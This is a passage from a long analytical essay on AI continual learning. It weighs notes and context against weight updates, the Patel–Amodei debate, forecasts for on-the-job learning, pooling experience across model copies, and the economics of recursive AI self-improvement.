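the difference in performance on the same task between a system that kept its experience and one that lost it. The paper recommends two further comparisons. Giving the model its entire history shows whether organized notes help more than extra text does, and giving it a fixed reference source shows whether accumulating experience adds anything. For systems that learn by changing their weights, resetting is harder than deleting a database.

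*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has agents repeatedly attempt tasks in unfamiliar environments while the model stays the same. In one condition the agent loses its record after each attempt, and in another it sees as much of the record of earlier attempts as space allows. The method Agent Workflow Memory instead turns successful attempts into reusable procedures.

*Use and Disuse* (2026) compared several memory systems with a plain agent on three benchmarks. Most did better than the plain agent, but some did no better or did worse. On one benchmark, the agents learned after each task whether they were right and saw a reference answer, which is much clearer feedback than most jobs provide. In OpenAI's comparison on the ARC-AGI-3 games, keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing older material almost tripled its score, which suggests that memory can help a great deal, at least in puzzle games.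 No comparable result shows how much retained experience helps over months of professional work.

### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

Some AI researchers think that no system of notes could replace learning that changes a model's weights, and that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning just by imitating text. Their argument begins with programs such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing millions of games against itself. Its weights changed as it played, and it found strategies that nobody had shown it.

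Suppose a second network is trained, as a language model is, to predict the moves of such a program while the program learns a video game from scratch. Developers then freeze the second network's weights and let it play. It may play about as well as the program did at the end. But to keep improving as the program would have, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of further weight changes without changing its own weights. With unlimited computing power, it could work out the program's learning method and run it. A real network can only learn the closest imitation its fixed design allows, which probably won't include a second, full-scale learning method.

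By this argument, a language model can imitate what an expert writes today, but not the years of change that would turn that person into an expert in a field that doesn't yet exist. The researchers illustrate this by imagining a model trained only on text from before the invention of linear algebra and then given a modern textbook on the subject. A human student would first get used to matrices, and after some weeks the later chapters would begin to make sense because her brain had changed. The model's weights would stay the same from page to page, and any notes it took would be more text about ideas it didn't understand. The researchers predict that it would fail at hard questions the book doesn't answer directly, though nobody has run this experiment.

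The argument doesn't show whether someone will find a good way to update weights during use. It applies most directly to models trained only to imitate, but developers now also train leading models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

Critics reply that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass through its layers. A model with $D$ layers can do about $D$ sequential steps of reasoning in one pass, but because it reads what it has already written, it can do up to about $TD$ steps over $T$ tokens. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits the way it processes text, and build on that explanation later. Reinforcement learning could reward notes that help with later problems. The sceptics answer that the textbook already contains good explanations, and that the model would still have to understand its own explanations in a single pass each time it used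 them.

The experiments so far give each side some support. Models gained little from the explanations in the Kalamang grammar, and the best score on CL-bench was below 25%, so they do struggle to apply new material. But GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games efficiently with fixed weights. This result doesn't settle the question, because those games probably require far fewer new ideas that build on one another than linear algebra does. How much the new ideas build on one another also matters in the practical case. The partner's rule about software needs only concepts that any current model already has, so a clear note could convey all of it.

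Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the more ambitious version of the reply, which Patel attributes to people optimistic about the AI companies' current approach. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, a model might fit six months of work into its input without needing to change its weights. New models could also inherit the notes of old ones, so ordinary training would still improve the weights every few months. However, a system that processed 200,000 tokens a day for 125 working days would accumulate 25 million tokens. Unless models can use inputs of that size reliably, the system will have to work mostly from summaries, which may omit details such as why a partner moved a fee.

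## Whether useful AI must learn on the job

Employers expect a new video editor to be much better at the job after six months than in the first week. Notes and retraining give AI systems some of that improvement, but nobody has shown that they give nearly all of it. This may not matter much, because a system could make up for learning poorly at work by starting with more knowledge than any new employee, or by reading all of the firm's written material before its first task.

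### Patel's argument that it must

By June 2025 Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast out of language models. He rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, and he still paid people to do the work. His essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast draws a general argument from this, which comes to three premises and a conclusion:

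- People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
- Language models don't improve in this way. Users can keep rewriting the instructions, but they are stuck with the abilities the model came with.
- Most jobs need such improvement, because much of what they require is particular to one firm or one person.
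- Until models can learn on the job, they will therefore do many parts of jobs without replacing the people who hold them.

Patel defended the claim about particular firms in a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently. He argued that building one training pipeline for this laboratory's macrophages, then another for its next small task, wouldn't be worthwhile when a person can learn each task from a short explanation.

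This is a claim about costs. Suppose a pipeline costs $C$ to build, saves $v$ each time someone uses it, and lasts for $n$ uses before the laboratory changes its methods. Building it pays only if

$$nv > C.$$

Suppose a pipeline costs $20,000 and saves the laboratory $10 a day for 250 working days. The total saving is only $2,500, so the laboratory should keep asking the biologist. If the pipeline cost $500, the laboratory should build it. Patel's premise therefore holds only while custom training is expensive, and AI systems that could set up the training themselves would make it cheaper.

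Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told Patel that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, because companies could easily collect enough data on each task. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if progress stopped. He gave no calculation, and his estimate was about the models of June 2025, which are now well out of date. He was also estimating job losses, whereas Karnofsky's wages test is based on tasks. A model that could do four-fifths of the tasks in every office might come close to passing that test even if every office still needed most of its staff.

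Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), argued that AI could transform the economy even if it could not replace employees. He expected that if models stayed at their current level, firms would reorganize their work around what the models could do rather than give up on them for not fitting jobs designed for people. If he is right, AI could have this effect without learning on the job, even if it would need to do so to replace an employee.

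In the most recent version of his argument, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel doubts that AI systems can do whole jobs as competently as people if they can pass only text files from one session to the next. He argues that at some point experience has to accumulate in the "brain".

### Amodei's reply about code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed this with Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked when an AI system would be able to pick up the skill his video editors have after six months. Amodei described a system that would watch the earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them online, study the history of edits, and question Patel and his staff. He thought one of the main obstacles was that models could not yet use a computer reliably enough. Patel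 replied that he would still be unable to help the model improve at the job the way he could help an employee.

Amodei then said that users of Anthropic's coding agent have plenty of complaints, but its lack of a year's experience at the company is not one of their main ones. Patel thought this was because a codebase, the full set of a program's source files, works as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei agreed that the model gets what it needs from the code, but he thought this supported his own view. A new programmer might need six months to understand a codebase, he said, but the model "just did it in the context".

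Both points can be true. A model doesn't need months of experience if a firm's records contain what a newcomer would need and the model can take them in and use them. How many jobs meet those conditions is a separate question, and even programming meets them only partly. ezyang (2026), a programmer's blog, considers what it would take for a language model to act like a senior engineer. Someone could write out all the relevant context, but would have to do so again for every project. The model could instead collect it, but might have to talk to people to get some of it. Source code shows how a program works but gives much less information about which alternatives the team tried and dropped.

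Patel asked why the gains in programming were so hard to see from outside. He cited a study in which experienced developers working on software they already knew felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and guessed that coding models were speeding up its work overall by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Neither figure is strong evidence about whether AI must learn on the job. Because the developers in the study already knew the software, a model that could absorb a codebase quickly had less to offer them than it would have offered a newcomer. Amodei's figure is a guess, and he heads the company that sells the models.

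When Patel pointed out that in most fields new employees become valuable only after several months, Amodei gave two reasons why AI might not need that period. Training on large amounts of text and many kinds of tasks already gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has. A model can also learn within a session from a million tokens of input, which he compared to days or weeks of human learning. He thought these together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and was confident they were enough to earn trillions of dollars. He acknowledged there might be gaps, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

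A million tokens is much less than six months' experience, which could easily come to 25 million. Patel noted that the longest input models accept had grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that people report worse results with very long inputs. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said results get worse when developers train a model on short inputs and then run it on long ones, and that the remedy is to train on long inputs and find enough computer memory to process them.

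### Making do with context and notes

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that most of the field treats continual learning as a problem of managing the model's context. Several people who know the limits of current memory systems expect better versions of them to be enough. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in August 2025 that language models do reason, though not as people do, and that he expected the same of continual learning. He argued that models already pick up hints from their input very quickly, and that newer models trained to reason use that input better. If such systems were deliberately given far more context, he thought they would "look indistinguishable from continual learning".

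The policy writer Dean Ball changed his mind after using the coding agents of February 2026. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier ones. It might point out that an unrelated project two months before had run into trouble because a dataset needed an extra preparation step to work with a certain tool, then plan for that step. A programmer would learn the same thing over weeks on the job, and Ball saw no reason not to count what the model did as the same kind of learning. But the model found the lesson in files that earlier work had left on his computer, so his example is good evidence for Amodei's view of programming and much weaker evidence about jobs that leave no such files.

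Mowshowitz thought that Patel had given up on notes too early. Patel could save his rewritten paragraphs and supply a selection at the start of each session. He could also note in the code itself why an improvement was made, so that the model would see the reason before undoing the change. In February 2026 Mowshowitz also argued against putting such lessons into the weights. A better model comes out every few months, so a user who had trained the old one would have to repeat the training or stay a model behind, whereas notes can be moved to the new model at once. He expected it to be clear by the end of the year that skill files and context were good enough, but in August it wasn't clear to Patel.

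People who favour notes also admit that notes don't work very well yet. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that current models are probably still poor at judging what a fresh copy will lack and how it will react to a note. A model that got better at this would pass on more information, but better reasoning would still require a new model.

### Training first and deploying many copies

A developer can also teach a skill once, before release, and let every copy of the model use it. AI companies already pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In his December essay, Patel argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

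When Patel raised this in February, Amodei answered that the companies aren't trying to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early language model, had learned from a narrow range of text and performed poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things its developers hadn't specifically trained it to do. He expected practice on a wide enough range of tasks to have a similar effect. A simpler answer is that teaching a common skill once costs less than having each copy learn it separately. The December essay accepts this for tools such as browsers but argues that people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company.

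Further training can teach a model some of that specific knowledge. Some critics have suggested specializing models in stages. A legal AI company could train a general model on legal work and adapt it to each country's law, and a large law firm could then adapt it for its own departments. They think this is still uncommon because general models improve so quickly that a specialized one is soon out of date. If progress stopped, as Patel assumes in the 25% estimate, each specialized model would stay useful for longer. That would raise $n$ in the cost comparison, so more of these models would pay for themselves.

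Mowshowitz added that Patel was comparing AI tools built with modest effort to people who had taken enormous effort to train. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and many employees lose money for their firms for years. A firm could justify a similar investment in a specialized model, particularly if the model passed unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as a junior employee would.

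Running such models costs more for small users than for large ones. Computers run a set of weights efficiently only when they use it to handle many requests at once. Patel's August predictions put the efficient number for DeepSeek V3, a large model, at more than 2,400. An individual with a private set of weights might use over a hundred times as much computing power per request as a large company would. This assumes that learning changes all the weights, and small add-on components would avoid much of this extra computing. On these figures, a bank could have its own model before a podcaster could. The critics don't see this as a serious problem, because they think AI could transform an economy by automating enough large sectors, even if it never learned niche work such as editing one unusual podcast.

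### Automating AI research first

In his comment on Patel's essay, Greenblatt suggested another reason AI might not need to learn on the job to be useful. He predicted that AI systems will probably automate AI research completely before they match the best people at learning from limited experience. Developers can compensate for this weakness with scale, by building many practice environments, using a lot of computing power where feedback is scarce, and training on far more data than a person could see. Greenblatt called one such strategy "learn once deploy many".

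Part of his reasoning was a calculation about computing power. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and expected training runs of $10^{27}$ soon. The ratio is

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300.$$

If a model learned as much per operation as a very capable person does, one training run would equal thousands of lifetimes of learning, and the model would become vastly superhuman almost at once. Automating AI research probably doesn't require anything so extreme, so it should come first. The calculation depends on estimates of the brain's computation that could be wrong by a large factor. Greenblatt also noted that models might learn as much as people from each example but need far more computation, in which case the jump to superhuman ability would be slower.

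Automated researchers could then look for the missing method of learning, but Patel calls this "super implausible" in his December essay. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it. He adds that if AI companies expected to automate research soon, they wouldn't bother to teach models to make PowerPoint slides.

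The point about slides is weak, because the companies also need revenue from customers to fund their research. The other objection is more serious. A researcher can discover how to build an ability without having it, but long research projects require learning from one's own failed experiments, which is close to what Patel says models lack. Much depends on how similar AI research is to programming. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of the year, models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades. The prediction covered only tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. On these, it expected models to reach 90% reliability only when the work takes people roughly hours or days. If this forecast is right, models can do much of the engineering in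 AI research without learning on the job, but it doesn't show whether they can decide which experiments to run.

Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning limited models in most useful work. In June 2025, coding agents could not match what a person does in three hours, and he blamed confusion and poor planning. Those weaknesses have since diminished a lot. His objection is probably weaker now, because learning may become the main limit once the others are gone.

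### The case that something is missing

Several prominent researchers agree with Patel that the gap is important. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, listed continual learning, reliable computer use and sufficient intelligence among the things agents lacked, and thought fixing them all would take about a decade. Founders of the start-up Engram said in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that what limits models' usefulness is understanding new and changing contexts, rather than raw intelligence. Engram sells a product meant to solve this problem, so its founders have a financial interest in the claim.

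Hendrycks, Song and colleagues included long-term memory in their definition of AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing long-term memories. The project's website still lists only those two models, so later models have no official score.

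The weights make such learning necessary for AGI almost automatically. A system that scores zero on it can't get more than 90% overall, and a score above 95% requires more than half of the points for it. This follows from how the test defines AGI, so it isn't evidence that an economy needs AI with this ability. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) uses a looser definition and reaches the opposite conclusion, that AGI is here, although it accepts that current models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months.

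Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a more substantial reason in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). A model can imitate long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in its input, but he and Hiscott called this a "capability contortion" that is not practical over weeks or months. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps between GPT-5 and AGI, but thought long-term memory would need a breakthrough. They expected that breakthrough to be about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, but smaller than the invention of the transformer.

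### Forecasts

The forecasts below use different standards, which explains much of the spread between them.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is supposed to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome several weaknesses, including this one | About a decade |
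| Khoja | October 2025 | A model scores above 95% on the AGI definition | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Amodei | February 2026 | One model learns continually on the job | A "good chance" within one or two years |
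| Amodei | February 2026 | An AI video editor is as good as a person after six months on the job | About 50% within one to three years |

Patel, the best-known advocate of the view that continual learning is necessary, has made two roughly consistent forecasts. In December he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but only as a first step. He also predicted that by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning, AI would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year but would still not have automated all knowledge work, because some other ability would turn out to be missing.

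Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects learning on the job to arrive earlier because he assumes that research will speed up. He expected a superhuman programmer around early 2028, followed by fully automated AI research, which would produce in months what might otherwise have arrived in 2032. In his scenario, learning on the job starts in a clumsy form, with developers retraining the model every week, and later every day, on new data that includes its work. If the superhuman programmer arrives late, his date for learning on the job moves back too. By the time he replied to Patel, he had moved his median date for rapid AI self-improvement from 2027 to 2028.

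The small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers found little agreement among the nine people whose answers it reported, not all of whom answered every question. Four of six gave a probability above 50% that the first transformative AIs will be continual learners, and three of those went above 70%. Five of seven gave a probability below 50% that such agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those went below 30%. One respondent who gave 40% would have said 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected to wait 10 to 15 years. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Two respondents thought the survey's definition required changes to the weights, so they may have been forecasting something narrower. The first transformative AIs could also be continual learners without needing the ability,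 if it happened to arrive first.

### What would tell the views apart

More progress in programming won't settle the disagreement, because Patel and Amodei both expect it. Programs serve as a written memory, and a computer can also test them quickly. Jobs with only one of these advantages would be more informative. A lawyer who drafts contracts for long-standing clients has thick files but may not find out for years whether a clause was good. A telephone salesperson knows within minutes whether a call worked, but much of what she knows about her customers isn't written down. If AI systems match experienced staff at drafting contracts but keep falling behind in sales, missing records are probably the obstacle, which would fit Patel's argument. If they do well in sales and badly at drafting, quick feedback matters more.

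Firms can also create records. Suppose a company spends six months transcribing its meetings and calls and saving every correction, then gives it all to a new AI system. If the system does as well as an employee who was there throughout, reading can replace experience in that job. If it does no better than a system without the records, better note-taking is unlikely to help. Patel's podcast would be a good place to try this, because the interviews, the edits and the audience's reactions are already recorded. Amodei's forecast for the video editor falls between February 2027 and February 2029, several years before Patel expects a system to learn any office job as well as a person.

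A system that does a small firm's taxes would impress people but would be a less useful test. Patel gives even odds that by 2028 an AI system will be able to find the receipts, chase the missing invoices and file the forms as well as a competent manager could in a week. That is four years earlier than his date for learning on the job, so he evidently thinks the work can be done without such learning. Most of the information is in emails and accounts, and the system can ask people for the rest.

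How easily firms change suppliers may be a better sign. Patel points out in his August predictions that a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code without any real loss. He expects this to change once models learn from each customer, because leaving a supplier would then be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. Notes don't tie a firm to a supplier in this way, because any model can read them. Notes would therefore have been enough if AI replaced large numbers of employees while firms still switched suppliers freely. But if firms paid much more to keep a model that had worked for them for a year, even when they could take all its notes to a competitor, the model would probably have learned something that the notes left out.

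## How better learning could become broad capability

An AI system that learned one firm's bookkeeping as well as an employee does would be useful to that firm, but it might be no better at law or nursing than before. Learning makes a system broadly capable only if lessons from one job help it with others, or if it can learn many jobs cheaply enough not to need that help. The argument that learning on the job would trigger a sudden change relies on developers being able to copy a model, run the copies in thousands of workplaces at once, and combine what the copies learn, which is impossible with human workers.

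### Two ways to define general intelligence

Some definitions of intelligence make the link between learning and capability automatic. In 2019 François Chollet, who created the first of the ARC puzzle tests, defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Suppose one system passes an accounting exam after studying a million past papers, and another passes it after reading one textbook. By Chollet's definition the second system is more intelligent, but an employer who only needs the exam passed wouldn't care which one it used.

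Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote this definition and propose a similar one. They want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would judge such a system by how quickly it acquires new skills.

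Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general, because people adapt well only to the kinds of tasks evolution prepared them for. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, yet a program that beats him isn't particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

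They also think speed of learning is easier to measure than a list of abilities, because the list never ends. This advantage seems smaller than they suggest, because someone still has to choose new tasks to time the system on, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

Other definitions are based on what a system can already do, as is most of the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that could beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A model with frozen weights could qualify as AGI if its developers had taught it enough beforehand. Under such definitions, better learning is only one possible cause of general capability, and its effect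 has to be shown.

The benefit of better learning depends partly on how long jobs last. Imagine a system that scores 80 out of 100 on its first day and never improves, and another that starts at 50 and gains a point a day until it reaches 100. On a 30-day job, the first averages 80 and the second about 65. On a 200-day job, the second averages about 94.

Variety matters in the same way. Genewein and colleagues base their terms loosely on the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every task a computer could simulate and gives simpler tasks more weight. No system can be prepared in advance for infinitely many tasks, so a high score requires learning, and the two kinds of definition converge as the range of tasks grows. A real economy has only thousands of occupations, so preparation could go much further there.

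A reader of Patel's December essay suggested a test in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Developers already train models in many practice environments, and they could check whether models with more of this training pick up new tasks faster in use, without further training. The result would show whether learning many jobs makes a model a better learner or only adds one skill per job.

### Pooling what the copies learn

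In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that once AI can learn on the job, copies of a model will do different jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learn. One AI would then in effect be learning every job in the world. He thinks such an AI might "functionally become a superintelligence" quite rapidly, without further progress in algorithms.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) gives a rough picture of how this might work, which Patel credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialized agents would do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on them in a batch. The next agents would presumably start from the improved model.

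The benefit of adding copies depends on how often they discover something new. Patel expects diminishing returns. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Let the first copy in a job learn one unit, and let the $n$th copy add $1/n$ of a unit that no earlier copy found. Together, $N$ copies learn

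$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln N + 0.58.$$

A thousand copies learn about 7.5 units and a million learn about 14.4, so having a thousand times as many copies less than doubles the amount learned.

A commenter accepted this for consulting but not for AI research or physical work. In those jobs, he or she argued, useful experience has such a long tail that even the billionth copy of a researcher would see important things that the rest had not. The rate at which new lessons run out makes an enormous difference:

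| What the $n$th copy adds | Total for 1,000 copies | Total for 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n^2$ | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| $1/n$ | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 62 | 1,999 |

Neither Patel nor the commenter offers data on which row fits which job. But diminishing returns within a job weaken Patel's claim less than they seem to, because it is about breadth. If the $1/n$ rule holds and a million copies are spread evenly over 1,000 occupations that have no lessons in common, they learn about 7,500 units in total, compared with 14.4 if they all do the same job. Pooling would therefore be much better at making a system competent in many jobs than at making it extraordinary in one. Such a system could easily meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI and still fall far short of their definition of superintelligence.

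The example also treats each lesson as independent of the others, but many lessons take time to learn. A million copies that each work for one day accumulate about 2,700 years of experience in total, but none of them sees an entry it made in January cause a failed audit in December.

Even when one copy of an AI system has learned something valuable, three things could stop other copies from benefiting. The first is confidentiality. An accounting firm would be very unlikely to let its AI system share clients' finances with a model that also works for competitors. Much of what the firm needs to protect, such as which supplier sends invoices twice, is of little use elsewhere. A better method of finding duplicate invoices would be useful to everyone, but the firm might consider it a trade secret, and someone would have to remove all client information before sharing it.

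Lessons can also conflict. If one firm charges software to the team that uses it and another charges it all to IT, a model that learned an average of the two rules would often be wrong at both. It needs to learn that the answer depends on the firm. Each firm's rule could stay in that firm's notes, while the shared model learns to check for it.

Changes to the weights can also be hard to merge. Genewein and colleagues point out that copies that are alike can share averaged weight updates, but agents that have specialized for months may no longer be alike. Goldfeder and colleagues add that training one model on several tasks helps when the tasks have a common structure, but can hurt when they compete for the same weights, an effect called negative transfer. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each input to a specialized subset of their weights.

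Copies can instead train on records of each other's work. But Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. For example, an accountant might phone each supplier before approving a series of unusual payments, all of which turn out to be genuine. If her records leave out the calls, a model trained on them could learn that unusual payments are safe to approve.

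Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from negative transfer and similar arguments that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. If they are right, fast learning would lead to many specialists rather than one system that knows every job. Customers might hardly notice, since software could pass each task to the right specialist. But no single system would have the combined knowledge that leads Patel to expect a superintelligence.

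### Whether computers could afford the learning

Greenblatt compared a training run of $10^{27}$ operations with a human lifetime of perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$. The comparison suggested that efficient learning would make AI vastly superhuman almost at once, but he cautioned that AI might need far more computation than a person to learn from each example.

To see how much this caveat matters, let $k$ be the number of times more computation an AI needs than a person to learn the same amount. A single training run then pays for

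$$\frac{10^{27}}{k \times 3 \times 10^{23}} \approx \frac{3{,}300}{k}$$

lifetimes of learning. If $k$ is 100, this is still 33 lifetimes, but if $k$ is 10,000 it is only a third of one. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If that continued, growth would make up for a factor of 100 in a little over three years and a factor of 10,000 in less than seven. High costs would then delay the jump rather than prevent it, though it is far from certain that spending can keep growing at this rate.

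The comparison counts only computation, but 3,300 lifetimes of learning also require 3,300 lifetimes of material to learn from. Some critics think the main shortage is of this material. They argue that a system gets good at solving problems only if it has a supply of real ones, which come from slow, expensive work in the world. Simulations can provide practice in programming or games, but faster computers don't shorten the wait for other people, such as a client who has to answer an email.

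Pooling the experience of many copies could fill much of this gap. If a lifetime is 70 years, a million copies working around the clock at human speed would gather 3,300 lifetimes of experience in about 12 weeks. The two arguments therefore depend on each other, because the copies supply the experience and the training runs turn it into ability. Many of these lifetimes would be nearly identical, though, so unless the copies did very different work, the system would learn much less than it would from 3,300 distinct lifetimes.

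### Learners that help build better learners

AI systems that do AI research could also improve the methods by which later systems learn. This loop could produce new knowledge, whereas Lenat's reading loop could only work through what people had already written. Genewein and colleagues describe several forms of it. AI can write better code and designs for its successors or leave them tools, proofs and notes to use or train on, and groups of AIs can free up resources by dividing the work. Some people call the accumulation of such tools and notes "continual learning", and pooling them across copies of a system is one example.

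A loop of this kind always gives some benefit, but it speeds up by itself only if it is strong enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training computation. As researchers make the easier discoveries, further progress takes more effort. A more capable model can supply some of that effort, and the loop sustains an acceleration if

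$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The number $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The number $c$ measures how many points a model gains as efficiency rises.

Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1 because efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate $c$ at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to come as quickly, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by at least about 15%.

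Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would increase research effort by less than half. Without more people and computers, progress would slow. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

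The 9% average is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity, Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and total research output rises by less than the speed of people's tasks. But the current figure could be higher than the average. If the first eight points had no effect and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, it would be well over 15%.

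The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of algorithmic progress of tenfold a year for the entire process of building a model. Using it instead of threefold raises $r$ to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below even the 9% average. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, $r$ is lower and the threshold is higher. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

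A run of impressive new models is weak evidence that AI self-improvement has become a self-sustaining feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. This can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as a higher starting level of research productivity.

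Even a self-sustaining loop might not make AI broadly capable, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in these abilities and in other work that computers can easily check, such as mathematics and programming. The acceleration could also be brief if AI can't improve every necessary step. Suppose training a model costs $100, split equally between two necessary steps, and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost can't fall below $50, however good AI gets at that step.

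AI may also run out of the kind of research it does best. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and cites several researchers who think AI is so far getting only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that participants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times and let them spend up to $10,000. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4%, but the agents made only small contributions.

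Finding a better way to learn is probably harder than tuning a program that already works. Contest entrants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Failures show up quickly when the test is how fast a small model trains, but a method for learning on the job might take months of work to evaluate. Genewein and colleagues think that recursive improvement could stall for lack of good feedback, and that digital researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. If each comparison of two learning methods took six months, fast researchers could run many comparisons at once but could act on the results only twice a year. Short tests that reliably predict long-term learning would remove much of this delay.

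Cunningham and colleagues describe how narrow progress could lead to broad capability. An AI that is trying only to raise benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its weights in use. Other systems could then use that algorithm to learn the jobs that the research loop had left out. The loop itself would not have needed this kind of learning at the start.

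### When better learning would be a trigger

Patel's argument that pooled learning would quickly produce a superintelligence requires several things to be true at once.

| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
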